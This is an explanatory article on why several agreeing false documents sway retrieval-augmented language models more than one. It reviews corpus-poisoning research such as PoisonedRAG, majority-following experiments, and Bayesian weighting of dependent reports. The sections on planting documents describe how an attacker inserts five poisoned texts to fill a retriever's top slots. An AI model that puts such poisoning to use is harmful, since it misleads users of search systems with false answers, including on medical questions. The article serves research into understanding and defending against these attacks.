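# Why several agreeing false documents persuade a language model more than one: consensus effects in retrieval-augmented generation

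## How a model comes to read several documents that agree

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a question by fetching documents from a collection and giving them to a language model together with the question. The language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, then writes the answer. Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity all work this way, which lets them use facts that are newer or more specialised than those in the model's training data.

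The retrieved documents often repeat one another. When several make the same claim, the model's answer tends to follow it, and can do so even when the claim is false. The consensus effect is this increase in a claim's influence as more retrieved documents state it. It applies to ordinary errors, which spread when people copy one another, and to deliberate attacks, in which someone plants false documents where a RAG system will find them.

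### From a question to five documents

Suppose someone asks a system what year the Veldmoor Bridge, an invented example, opened. The true answer is 1931. The system holds a collection of texts, perhaps from the web or a company's own files. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a study of planted documents that much later work builds on, used three such collections, the smallest of which held 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. No system gives a model that much text for every question, so a program called a retriever ranks the texts first.

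The usual retriever turns each text into a long list of numbers, an embedding, in such a way that texts on similar matters get similar lists. It does the same to the question and then scores every text by how well the two lists match:

score(question, text) = sim( f_Q(question), f_T(text) )

Here f_Q and f_T are the programs that produce the lists for questions and texts, respectively, and sim measures how close two lists are, often by summing the products of their matching entries. The system keeps the k texts with the highest scores. Zou and colleagues set k to 5 by default, a common choice in the field. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) retrieved 100 candidates and used a second ranking program, a reranker, to cut them to five. In the benchmark from *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), 503 of the 508 questions with live web results come with exactly five documents. Systems rarely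 give the model a long document in full, and this benchmark represents each web page by a window of text that fits the question.

The system joins the five passages and the question into one text, called the context, and the model reads this text before writing its answer. In effect, the context has five slots, one for each passage.

The score doesn't measure whether a text is true or where its author got the information. A page ranks high because it resembles the question, and pages that resemble the same question tend to resemble each other, so the top results can easily all cover the same material. Suppose the top five results for the Veldmoor Bridge are the town archive's page, a newspaper report of the opening, a national register of bridges, and two travel guides whose writers took the date from the register. All five give the date as 1931, but only three of the writers found it out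 for themselves.

Copying on this scale is not unusual. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a near-duplicate detector on 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the true matches they labelled were news-agency stories, articles shared among papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. The real share is probably higher, since their sample held only about 28% of the full archive and many articles' near-copies fell outside it.

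### What the model would have answered anyway

A model's prior is the answer it would give without any documents, together with its confidence in that answer. Researchers measure it by asking the question alone. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) uses 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, which makes the measurement simple. Naphade rescaled the probabilities a model assigned to "Yes" and "No" so that they added up to one. This gives P(Yes | question) without the documents and P(Yes | question, documents) with them, and the difference between the two is the documents' effect.

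A model's priors can be poor. When Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, asked Qwen3.5-35B-A3B factual questions without any context, it answered 43.4% correctly and 44.6% incorrectly. Priors also complicate experiments, because a model that already has an answer may ignore documents for reasons unrelated to their number. Metales and colleagues dealt with this by making claims about invented people. With no report attached, none of the four models they tested (Llama 3.2 3B, phi4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) accepted more than 1% of the false claims, so any acceptance above that rate was due to the reports.

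A knowledge conflict arises when the retrieved documents disagree with one another or with the model's prior. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), treats these as separate types and traces both to outdated information and misinformation. If a model's prior gives the year of an event as 1947 and all five retrieved pages give 1931, the context conflicts with the prior. If one of the five pages gives 1947 instead, the documents also conflict with one another.

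The best-known public case is from May 2024, when Google's search advised people to add glue to pizza sauce. The advice came from a joke in a forum thread. Pham and Tran argue that the model had the knowledge to reject it but followed the page anyway. Their account doesn't involve several agreeing documents, so when a model gives a wrong answer from a context full of them, their agreement may not be the cause.

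In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), Google Search returned at least two different answers for about 25% of unambiguous questions. Pham and Tran cite a much higher figure from Yuan and colleagues (2026), who found contradicting paragraphs for 57% of web queries. The two figures probably count different things, so the gap between them is weak evidence of any trend. In the 2024 paper, the conflicted questions had 2.47 distinct answers on average, and in only 29% of them did at least half the documents support a single answer. Many natural conflicts are therefore scattered across answers rather than split between a solid majority and a lone dissenter, and five documents that all give the same wrong answer are a stronger signal than most searches produce.

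### Someone plants the documents

Zou and colleagues set out a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, and wants the system to give that answer whenever someone asks that question. The attacker can add a few documents to the collection. If the collection is built from the web, that might mean editing a Wikipedia page or putting up a website; if it consists of a company's private files, it would take an insider. The attacker cannot see the rest of the collection and has no access to the model, even to ask it questions. Zou and colleagues consider one attacker who knows nothing about the retriever and another who has a full copy of it.

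A poisoned document is a false document planted in this way for a chosen question. To work, it must rank among the top k and then change the answer. Experiments usually plant five for each question in a collection of millions, and if all five rank high enough, the model reads nothing else.

The standard measure of the damage is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = (targeted questions that get the attacker's answer) / (all targeted questions)

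Zou and colleagues targeted 100 questions in each of three datasets and counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's output. They then checked the outputs by hand. The automatic count seemed accurate enough on undefended systems. For questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it gave a success rate of 97% for both GPT-4 and PaLM 2, while the hand count gave 92% for GPT-4 and 98% for PaLM 2.

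In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran Llama-3-8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set whose questions need facts from more than one document. The attacker's answer appeared in 17 of the outputs before any false documents had been planted. A success rate that does not subtract such cases credits the attacker with the model's own mistakes. An automatic count can also include outputs that mention the false claim in order to reject it. With one poisoned document among the five, the automatic count on the same questions was 60 successes. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, it found 35, with 9 more that it could not decide. Because the success rate depends so much on the scorer, comparisons between studies that scored differently mean little, and small differences between attacks may mean nothing.

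### Four meanings of agreement

The phrase "several documents agree" covers four quantities that an experiment can, with some care, vary separately.

One factor is repetition, the number of times the claim appears. Metales and colleagues increased it by showing a model the same report three, five or ten times.

The number of named sources can also vary. Three reports that describe an event in the same words can be attributed to one newspaper or to three. Metales and colleagues tested both arrangements, changing only the source labels.

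The number of independent reports is harder to determine. An independent report is a document whose author gathered the information separately, whereas a copy repeats, edits or rewords another document. In the bridge example, the travel guides add two repetitions and two named sources to the case for 1931, but no independent report. If the register has the date wrong, so do the guides. Dependence is the degree to which documents share a source and so are right or wrong together. It may not show in the wording. Metales and colleagues use the word collusion for outlets that coordinate on a false claim without copying each other's text, and they acknowledge that their text-based methods cannot establish that two sources are independent. Naphade's closest test of independence compares several different documents with several paraphrases of one document, with web addresses and dates removed so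 that little besides the text could influence the model. Different documents are more likely to be independent than paraphrases are, but nobody checked whether the ones used here were.

Finally, the claim's share of the context can vary. Three reports that make the claim are the whole context when they appear alone, but less than a third of it when seven reports on other subjects are added. Metales and colleagues also ran this comparison, keeping the number of repetitions at three while the share fell.

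Most attack experiments change several of these factors at once. Suppose someone plants documents that date the Veldmoor Bridge to 1947, and the system still retrieves five documents. One planted document that ranks high replaces the lowest-ranked true one, such as a travel guide, while five replace all the true ones.

| In the context | No poisoned document | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents giving 1947 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
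| Sources named for 1947 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Reports of 1947 that could pass for independent | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Share of the documents giving 1947 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Documents giving 1931 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Independent reports of 1931 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The row on apparent independence needs a warning because one person wrote all five false documents, so they amount to a single source at most, however different they look. A reader who sees only the context has no sure way to know that and would have to weigh what look like five separate accounts.

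Discussions of majority-following tend to leave out the last two rows. Displacement is the loss of true documents from the context because false ones took their places. If m of the k slots hold false documents and the rest hold true ones, false documents outnumber true ones by m − (k − m) = 2m − k. With k at 5, going from one false document to five moves that difference from −3 to +5. Adding four false documents shifts the balance by eight because each one also removes a true document. Even a model that ignored how many documents agreed would give the false date, 1947, far more often in the five-document case, because no document in the context gives the true date, 1931.

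A context filled with agreeing false documents is close to the standard experimental condition. When Zou and colleagues planted five documents for five retrieval slots, without knowledge of the retriever, poisoned documents made up 96% of what the system retrieved on Natural Questions and almost all of it on HotpotQA. Their high success rates therefore come from contexts that rarely included a true document. Asking more models does not solve the problem either. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), three models from three vendors read uniformly poisoned documents, agreed at a rate of 0.96, and were wrong 99% of the time.

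Comparing one poisoned document with five cannot by itself show why the model's answer changed. Separating the causes requires experiments that delete true documents without adding false ones, add false documents while keeping the true ones in the same positions, or change the names on the documents without changing their text.

Three explanations of the consensus effect make different predictions about such experiments. According to the first, agreement is real evidence because each independent report makes a claim more probable, so a model that follows the larger group is reasoning soundly from what it can see. According to the second, models mistake repetition for support, so a claim gains influence each time it reappears, whether or not it comes from a new source. According to the third, one false document is usually enough to produce the false answer, and additional ones matter mainly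 because they make it more likely that a persuasive one reaches the context and that the context contains no true one.

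## When answers follow the larger group of documents

All three explanations start from the observation that when retrieved documents disagree, a language model usually gives the answer that the larger group supports. Experiments have shown this since 2023, at first on models that are now obsolete. They have also found models and questions for which the number of documents hardly matters.

Web results contradict each other often enough to make this a practical concern. The 57% rate that Pham and Tran cite comes from *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,814 real-world questions averaging 9.58 retrieved paragraphs each. That rate describes one benchmark rather than all web searches, and nine or ten paragraphs offer more chances of a contradiction than the usual five.

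### Two documents against one

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, gave eight models documents that disagreed and varied the number on each side. They first recorded each model's prior answer and had the model write a passage supporting it. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer. To keep only firm priors, they showed each model its own passage and dropped the question if the model changed its answer.

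In the main test, the model read a mixture of passages and chose between its prior answer, the rival answer and "uncertain". Xie and colleagues measured how often it kept the prior:

share keeping the prior = (prior answers) / (prior answers + rival answers)

This ratio excludes "uncertain" answers. It shows how far documents move a model, whether towards the truth or away from it, because the prior can be wrong. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about named people, places and works, ChatGPT answered 44.6% of questions correctly and 44.4% incorrectly without documents. In the PopQA results below, "for" counts the documents that support the prior, and "against" counts those that support the rival answer.

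| Model | 0 for, 2 against | 1 for, 2 against | 1 for, 1 against | 2 for, 2 against | 2 for, 1 against | 2 for, 0 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% | 99.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% | 89.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 32.5% | 52.3% | 63.0% | 80.4% | 99.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 83.7% | 91.7% |
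| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% | 96.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 29.5% | 45.9% | 56.2% | 74.6% | 98.6% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 75.7% | 87.7% | 99.1% |

The overall trend is clear, but it combines the effect of adding opposing documents with that of losing supporting ones. Comparing columns in the table roughly separates the two. Going from one document on each side to one supporting and two opposing adds an opposing document without removing a supporting one. The share keeping the prior falls by 21 percentage points on average across the eight models. Removing the only supporting document, which leaves two opposing ones, lowers the share by another 28 points. PaLM 2's identical figures in the first two columns look odd, since the corresponding figures on a second dataset are 18.1% and 52.9%. Without PaLM 2, the average falls are 18 and 32 points. With or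 without PaLM 2, losing the last supporting document lowered the share more than adding an opposing one did.

However, some of the added documents came from Wikipedia and others from ChatGPT, so the design cannot rule out that a second document influenced a model because it was more convincing than the first, rather than because there were now two.

With two documents on each side, all eight models kept the prior more often than they gave it up, and GPT-4 kept it in about half of its answers even when the documents supporting it were outnumbered two to one. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a prior can be informative, and a model that uses it to settle a tie is not obviously making a mistake. Seven of the eight models kept the prior more often with two documents on each side than with one on each side. Each side's share of the context was the same in both cases, so the answer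 depended on more than that share.

The tendency to follow the larger group varied a good deal between models and types of question. It was weaker on the second dataset, StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several facts. A second opposing document lowered the share of answers keeping the prior by only 10 points on average, and for four of the eight models the share changed by less than 3 points. Vicuna-7B kept its prior in 86% to 90% of its answers at every mixed ratio.

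Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, named this tendency "majority rule". They gave Llama 2 7B contexts of 5, 10 and 20 documents for questions from Natural Questions and varied the ratio of true to misleading documents (2:0, 2:1, 2:2, 1:2 and 0:2). The model leaned towards the answer that appeared more often. They ran this test on one small model, so it confirms the direction of the effect but doesn't show how widely it holds.

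In one experiment, eight models received equal numbers of true and misleading documents. Recall was the proportion of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's output. Adding the misleading documents cut recall from 71.0% to 41.8% for FLAN-UL2, the largest fall, and from 72.0% to 61.1% for ChatGPT, the smallest. In five of the eight models, the output also shared more of its wording with the misleading documents than with the true ones. ChatGPT had written the misleading documents for these questions, while the true ones came from Wikipedia, so the misleading ones may have fitted the questions better, a difference that the number of documents on each side doesn't capture.

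### More documents for one answer, none removed for the other

Most questions in these early tests had one right answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used questions with two right answers. For example, Michael Jordan's birth year is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. They ran two tests on Llama 3.3 70B, each with 200 questions, and counted an output as correct only if it gave both right answers and no false one.

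In the first test, every document was accurate and there were two right answers. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. When the model read all the documents together, its score fell by up to 8% as the support became more uneven. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's tendency to favour the better-supported answer and leave out the other.

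The fall is small, but it counts somewhat against the view that following agreement is sound reasoning, because three pages about the basketball player's birth are no evidence against a page about the professor's. A defender of that view could reply that the model took the larger number of pages as a hint about which Jordan the user meant. That would be a sensible guess in ordinary conversation, though it counted as a failure in the test.

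The second test kept one document for each right answer and added one, two or three documents that supported the same false answer. The score fell by 46%. All the true documents stayed in the context, so displacement cannot explain the drop. Under the strict scoring, an output that listed both right answers and the false one failed, as did one that gave only the false answer, so the 46% is not an attack success rate. Part of the drop may also come from the first false document alone rather than from agreement among several.

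### Eight against two on health questions

The largest swings in answers come from a study of medical advice, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025). It used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments (for example, whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy). Human assessors had already sorted documents on these questions into helpful ones, which agree with the medical consensus, and harmful ones, which contradict it. The researchers added six sets of machine-written false documents. A separate model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each answer matched the consensus.

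In the tests with uneven numbers, GPT-4.1 received ten passages, either eight helpful and two false or the reverse. The table shows results for the general health questions when the user's wording already leaned towards the correct answer and the false documents came from the most damaging set. It also includes the tests with fewer documents for comparison.

| Helpful | False | Answers matching the consensus |
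|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 39.1% with the helpful document first, 45.0% with it second |
| 2 | 8 | 4.35% |
| 8 | 2 | 100% |

A single false document was enough to ruin the answers when no accurate documents accompanied it, as the third explanation predicts. When accurate documents were also present, the answers depended heavily on the balance between accurate and false ones. Two false documents among eight helpful ones did no measurable harm.

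In the comparison between the two ten-passage contexts, Amirshahi and colleagues always put the larger group first, so number and position changed together. Position is probably not the main cause, since reversing the order of two documents changed the result by only about six points, but order could matter more among ten. One context also has six more false passages and six fewer helpful ones than the other, so the comparison can't separate the effect of adding false passages from that of losing helpful ones. The test used so few questions that each one changes the rate by about four points.

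GPT-4.1 did not always follow a false majority. On the COVID-19 questions, when false passages outnumbered helpful ones by eight to two, it gave the correct answer 93.8% of the time with the mildest set of false documents and 25% of the time with the most damaging set. Since the ratio was the same, the difference must be due to the content of the documents.

The researchers also let a reranker choose the ten passages from the whole collection, which held six machine-written false documents for every helpful one. False machine-written passages made up 92% of the selected passages for the COVID-19 questions and 94% for the others. When the user's wording was neutral, GPT-4.1 answered 24.9% of the COVID-19 questions correctly, compared with 86.3% without documents. For the other questions, it answered 13.0% correctly, compared with 88.9% without documents.

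### What makes a model easier or harder to move

Models hold on to well-known facts more firmly than obscure ones. Xie and colleagues ranked PopQA questions by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects and gave each model one document that supported its prior answer and one that contradicted it. GPT-4 kept its prior answer about 80% of the time on the most popular subjects, compared with 65.4% overall. Jin and colleagues also found that models relied on the documents for obscure facts and more on their priors as the subjects became better known.

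A model that answers a question correctly without documents can still be misled by a false one. GPT-4.1 did about equally well on the COVID-19 and general health questions when it had no documents. After reading one harmful document written by a person, it answered 70.3% of the COVID-19 questions correctly but 37.7% of the general health questions. The gap was similar for GPT-5, at 80.2% and 43.4%. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained these models more heavily against pandemic misinformation. Differences between the documents may also explain some of the gap, since the COVID-19 documents came from a collection of news articles and the others from a collection of general web pages.

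A model that keeps its answer when documents contradict it is not necessarily right. When Jin and colleagues gave ChatGPT three documents that contradicted its answer from memory, it kept 18% of its correct answers and 51% of its incorrect ones. The comparison is uneven because the documents contradicting correct answers were machine-written, while those contradicting incorrect answers were accurate. Still, three accurate documents in agreement failed to correct the model about half the time.

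The number of relevant documents probably affects a capable model's answer more than each claim's share of the whole context does. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one document supporting its prior answer and one supporting a rival answer, then added irrelevant passages. With one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT gave its prior answer 46.7% of the time and the rival answer 49.7%. With three, the figures were 45.6% and 48.8%, so the answers barely changed even though each claim's share of the context fell from a third to a fifth. Llama 2 7B did less well, and its rate of irrelevant answers rose from 2.6% to 13.1%.

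Wan and colleagues (2024) studied relevance among documents that take a side. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) describes their dataset, ConflictingQA, as a set of controversial questions combined with search results that each support Yes or No. *ConflictScore* (2026) gives the example "Is infinite scrolling a good web design technique?" Wan and colleagues found that models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored signs of quality that people look for, such as scientific references. A few pages that fit the question closely might therefore outweigh a larger group that fits it loosely. Naphade limited this problem in a test of repetition by keeping only the paragraph of each web page that best matched the question.

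The order of the documents can matter more than their number. With one document on each side, Llama 2 7B kept the answer it gave from memory 33.3% of the time when the document supporting that answer came first and 82.8% when it came second. This difference of nearly 50 points is about twice the effect of adding a second opposing document on the same model. For GPT-4, the order changed the rate by less than 2 points. Xie and colleagues shuffled the documents when they tested the effect of number, but an experiment that always puts one side first may measure the effect of position instead.

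The user's wording also affects accuracy. Without any documents, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the general health questions correctly when the wording leaned towards the right answer and 66.7% when it leaned towards the wrong one. Given eight passages from the most damaging false set and two helpful ones, it answered none correctly when the wording leaned towards the wrong answer.

System designers have most control over the instructions that tell a model how far to trust its documents. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, tested two such instructions on fifteen systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. One made the documents the main authority even when they seemed mistaken, and the other let the model prefer its own knowledge. The researchers edited one passage to support a false answer, then counted how often each system adopted that answer on questions it had answered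 correctly without documents. They did not vary the number of documents.

The instruction to trust the documents raised the rate of false answers by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the rate rose from 8.3% to 20.3% for GPT-5.6 and from 5.9% to 15.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. For four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average rose from 24.5% to 37.0%. Four systems trained specifically to search had the highest rates, averaging 37.6% even when the instruction allowed them to prefer their own knowledge.

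In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues checked whether deferring to documents at least helps when the model is wrong and the documents are right. They gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B unedited passages and questions the models had failed without documents. The stricter instruction changed the rate of correct answers by −2.1 points for Llama and +0.1 points for Qwen, neither clearly different from zero.

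These results affect how to interpret the tests that varied the number of documents, none of which used a model newer than GPT-4.1. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually resisted a single false passage on questions they could already answer, even under the stricter instruction. Because one false document is less often enough to change such models' answers, there are more cases in which a second or third could do so.

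## The view that following agreement is sound reasoning

A language model that answers from retrieved documents has only its prior and the documents' claims, and it cannot check those claims elsewhere. Agreement is therefore often the best evidence available. If three people looked into a matter separately and all give the same date, either the date is right or all three happened to arrive at the same wrong one. On this view, a model that follows the larger group does what a careful person would do, and when it goes wrong the fault lies in the documents.

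The view also implies that agreement should sometimes count for little. Experiments can test whether a model, like a sound reasoner, gains confidence from each independent report but not from copies, trusts reliable sources more than unreliable ones, and reaches the same answer whatever order the documents come in.

### How independent reports add up

Let H be the claim that the Veldmoor Bridge opened in 1931, and let R₁ to Rₙ be n reports. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds on H after reading them:

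P(H | R₁…Rₙ) / P(not H | R₁…Rₙ) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(R₁…Rₙ | H) / P(R₁…Rₙ | not H)]

The first factor on the right is the odds before reading. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable these reports are if H is true than if it is false.

Now suppose the reports are independent in the sense that, once the truth is given, one author's mistake makes another's no more likely. The probability of seeing all the reports is then the product of their separate probabilities, so the likelihood ratio is also a product, with one factor per report. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

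log-odds after = log-odds before + log[P(R₁ | H) / P(R₁ | not H)] + … + log[P(Rₙ | H) / P(Rₙ | not H)]

Suppose that 1931 and 1947 are the only possible dates, that the reader starts with even odds, and that each report is right 65% of the time, whichever date is true. Each report for 1931 then multiplies the odds of that date by 0.65/0.35, or 1.857, which adds 0.619 to the log-odds. One report raises the probability of 1931 from 0.50 to 0.65. Three independent reports add 1.857 to the log-odds, which makes the odds about 6.4 to 1 and the probability about 0.86. Five independent reports raise the probability to 0.96.

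A report for 1947 subtracts the same amount, so when all reports are equally reliable, only the margin between the two sides matters. Two reports against one give a probability of 0.65, the same as a single report. A reader who treats five documents as independent would give 1947 a probability of about 0.14 if one is planted for 1947 and the other four are true, and 0.96 if all five are planted. The attacker therefore gets the desired swing even though the reader's arithmetic is sound.

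The reader's prior is added to the same sum. A reader who is 90% sure of 1931 starts with log-odds of 2.197 in its favour. Three reports for 1947 lower the probability of 1931 to 0.58, and a fourth makes 1947 the more likely date, at 0.57. A stronger prior takes more reports to overturn, which fits the finding that models are harder to sway on well-known facts than on obscure ones.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and this makes agreement stronger evidence. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the general form. A report of answer v from a source that is right with probability r should change the log-odds of v against another answer y by

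log[r / (1 − r)] − log(probability that a mistaken report would give v if y were true)

If mistakes about the bridge are spread evenly over ten wrong years, each report multiplies the odds of its year against any other by 18.6 instead of 1.86, because independent mistakes would rarely give the same year. This factor is smaller when one wrong year is more common than the others, for example because an old guidebook misprinted the date.

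A classical argument also supports following majorities that are not unanimous. If each of three independent reports is right 65% of the time, the majority is right 72% of the time; with five reports the figure is 76%. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of independent voters grows, provided each is right more than half the time. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, notes that this guarantee can fail if all the voters reason from one shared body of evidence, because misleading evidence misleads even perfectly competent voters. Dietrich and List modelled this problem in 2004.

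### What a copy is worth

Suppose the second and third reports are perfect copies of the first. If the first report gives the date as 1931, the copies will too, whether or not it is true. The probability of seeing all three is 0.65 × 1 × 1 if the date is right and 0.35 × 1 × 1 if it is wrong. The ratio is still 1.857, so the probability that the date is right stays at 0.65, no matter how many copies are added.

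Real documents often fall between these cases. Two reporters at the same press briefing share any error in the briefing but also make slips of their own. A standard formula expresses the value of k such reports as an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number of reports = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. The formula assumes that each report is a numerical estimate with a normally distributed error, and that all the errors have the same variance and the same pairwise correlation. Under those assumptions, the average of k estimates has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, where σ² is the variance of a single estimate. The average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n, and setting the two variances equal gives the formula.

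Three reports count as three independent ones when their correlation, ρ, is 0, and as only one when it is 1. For values in between, the effective number of reports never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, three reports count as 1.875 independent ones, ten count as 2.7, and no number of reports counts as more than 3.33. A sound reader would therefore respond strongly to the second report from a common source and hardly at all to the twentieth.

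Bara measured the effect of ignoring this in more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent, which wrote reports on invented documents and extracted estimates from them. A formula that treated every report as independent then combined the estimates into a range for the true value. With one report from one piece of evidence, the range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports from the same evidence, that fell to 26%, because the formula narrowed the range as though each report added new information. The formula produced this overconfidence, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would weigh 32 documents itself.

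### What models do when the prompt states the dependence

Retrieved documents usually make claims rather than numerical estimates, and a true-or-false claim has no normally distributed error. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) worked out the exact weights for true-or-false claims and tested whether language models apply them.

Each of their test cases has a hidden state, 0 or 1, and two sources. Each source has its own reading of the state and issues three reports. Each report repeats the reading or, with some probability, flips it. The researchers varied the dependence between a source's reports, defined as the correlation between two of them being right, while keeping each report's accuracy at 65%. They did this by adjusting the accuracy of the reading and the chance of a flip together. At dependence 0, the reading is always correct and each report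 flips it 35% of the time, so the reports err independently. At dependence 1, the reading is correct 65% of the time and the reports never flip it, so a source's three reports are all right or all wrong.

The weight of three agreeing reports follows from Bayes' rule. At dependence 0.3, a source's reading is correct with probability 0.749 and each report flips it with probability 0.199. The chance that all three reports say 1 is

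- if the state is 1: 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ ≈ 0.387
- if the state is 0: 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ ≈ 0.135

The ratio is 2.87, which adds 1.054 to the log-odds. One independent report adds 0.619, so the three together count as much as 1.702 independent reports. From even odds, they raise the probability to 2.87/3.87, or 0.74. This is between the 0.65 for copies and the 0.86 that three independent reports would justify.

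| Dependence | Exact weight of three agreeing reports | Weight from the normal-error formula | Probability, starting from even odds | Weight given by claude-haiku-5-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0.86 | 3.908 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.875 | 0.74 | 2.640 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.364 | 0.69 | 2.177 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.65 | 2.914 |

The normal-error formula gives slightly too much weight when dependence is between 0 and 1. Most of the extra weight comes from the second report, which adds 0.527 at dependence 0.3, while the third adds only 0.176. When a source's reports split two to one, their exact weight is that of one report at every dependence below 1, so dependence affects the weight only when the reports agree.

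The main test used four models, claude-opus-5-5 and claude-haiku-5-5 from Anthropic and gpt-6.1-sol and gpt-6-luna from OpenAI, on 2,976 cases, 744 at each level of dependence. Each prompt contained the prior probability of the state (25%, 50% or 75%), an explanation of how the reports arose, the reports labelled by source, and numerical values for reliability and dependence. The model replied with a probability, and Shao and colleagues defined its error as the squared difference between that reply and the exact probability.

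Without any advice on how to count, claude-opus-5-5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 of the 2,976 cases, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 2,975. claude-haiku-5-5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level, as the table's last column shows, and nearly three times too much when they were fully dependent. gpt-6-luna gave them too little weight and often just repeated the prior. The two accurate models ran with reasoning switched on at a low setting, while the other two ran with it off, so the contrast may be due as much to the chance to work out a sum as to how the models generally treat evidence.

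The researchers then added a common remedy for double counting, which was an instruction to use only each source's earliest report and treat it as right 65% of the time. In every case, the answers from claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6.1-sol were within 0.001 of the value this instruction implies, and their average error at dependence 0 rose by 0.044.

This is because at dependence 0 the reports shared a source label but erred independently, so each one counted fully as evidence. If the prior odds are even and all six reports say 1, the exact probability is 0.98, but a reader who keeps one report per source arrives at 0.78. The increase of 0.044 is substantial, since even a perfect reader's expected squared error against the true state would be 0.133 at this level. The loss shrank as dependence rose and vanished at dependence 1, where counting each source once is correct.

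The effect on the other two models depended on their original mistakes. For claude-haiku-5-5, the instruction raised the error by 0.030 at dependence 0 and lowered it by 0.030 at dependence 1, and the effect changed sign somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. For gpt-6-luna, the instruction lowered the error by 0.014 at dependence 0 and had no clear effect at other levels of dependence. gpt-6-luna hardly followed the instruction. At dependence 0, it gave the rule's answer in only 1 of the 415 cases where that answer differed from the prior. It improved because the instruction moved some of its answers off the prior. An improvement under such an instruction therefore does not prove that the model had been double counting.

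Two milder interventions changed much less. Grouping the reports under their sources made little difference on average. A note that copies add nothing, but that different reports from one source may add something, never raised the error of any of the four models by more than 0.0002. In a version of the test with a slightly different prompt, two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave three fully dependent reports a weight of 3.4 and 5.5, respectively, instead of 1.

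These results show that some current models can weigh agreement correctly, including in the awkward middle cases, but they don't show that models weigh retrieved documents this way. The prompts stated how reliable a report was and which reports depended on each other, and a retriever supplies neither. Even copies and rewordings carried the identifier of the report they came from. When claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6.1-sol gave a copy and a paraphrase the same weight, they were reading a label, which is much easier than noticing dependence from the text.

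An additional test still gave the prior and the reliability as numbers but described the dependence in words, at one of four levels. claude-opus-5-5 came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and gpt-6.1-sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 before. Missing that target is not a reasoning error, since nobody could compute the exact figure from a verbal description. Both models still adjusted their weights to the dependence in roughly the right way. The wording may not explain the whole change in results, because the test also ran at a later date and, for claude-opus-5-5, through a different service.

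### Reports that meet an existing answer

Kawada and Kellis studied a less tidy situation, in which a model already favours an answer and a message proposes another. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families, mostly on problems with checkable answers. They summarise the results in what they call the evidence-integration law:

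log-odds after = w × (log-odds before) + tilt

The log-odds compare the proposed answer with an alternative. The tilt is the message's push toward the proposed answer, and w is the weight on the model's prior. Bayes' rule requires w to be 1. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so all nine gave their priors too little weight.

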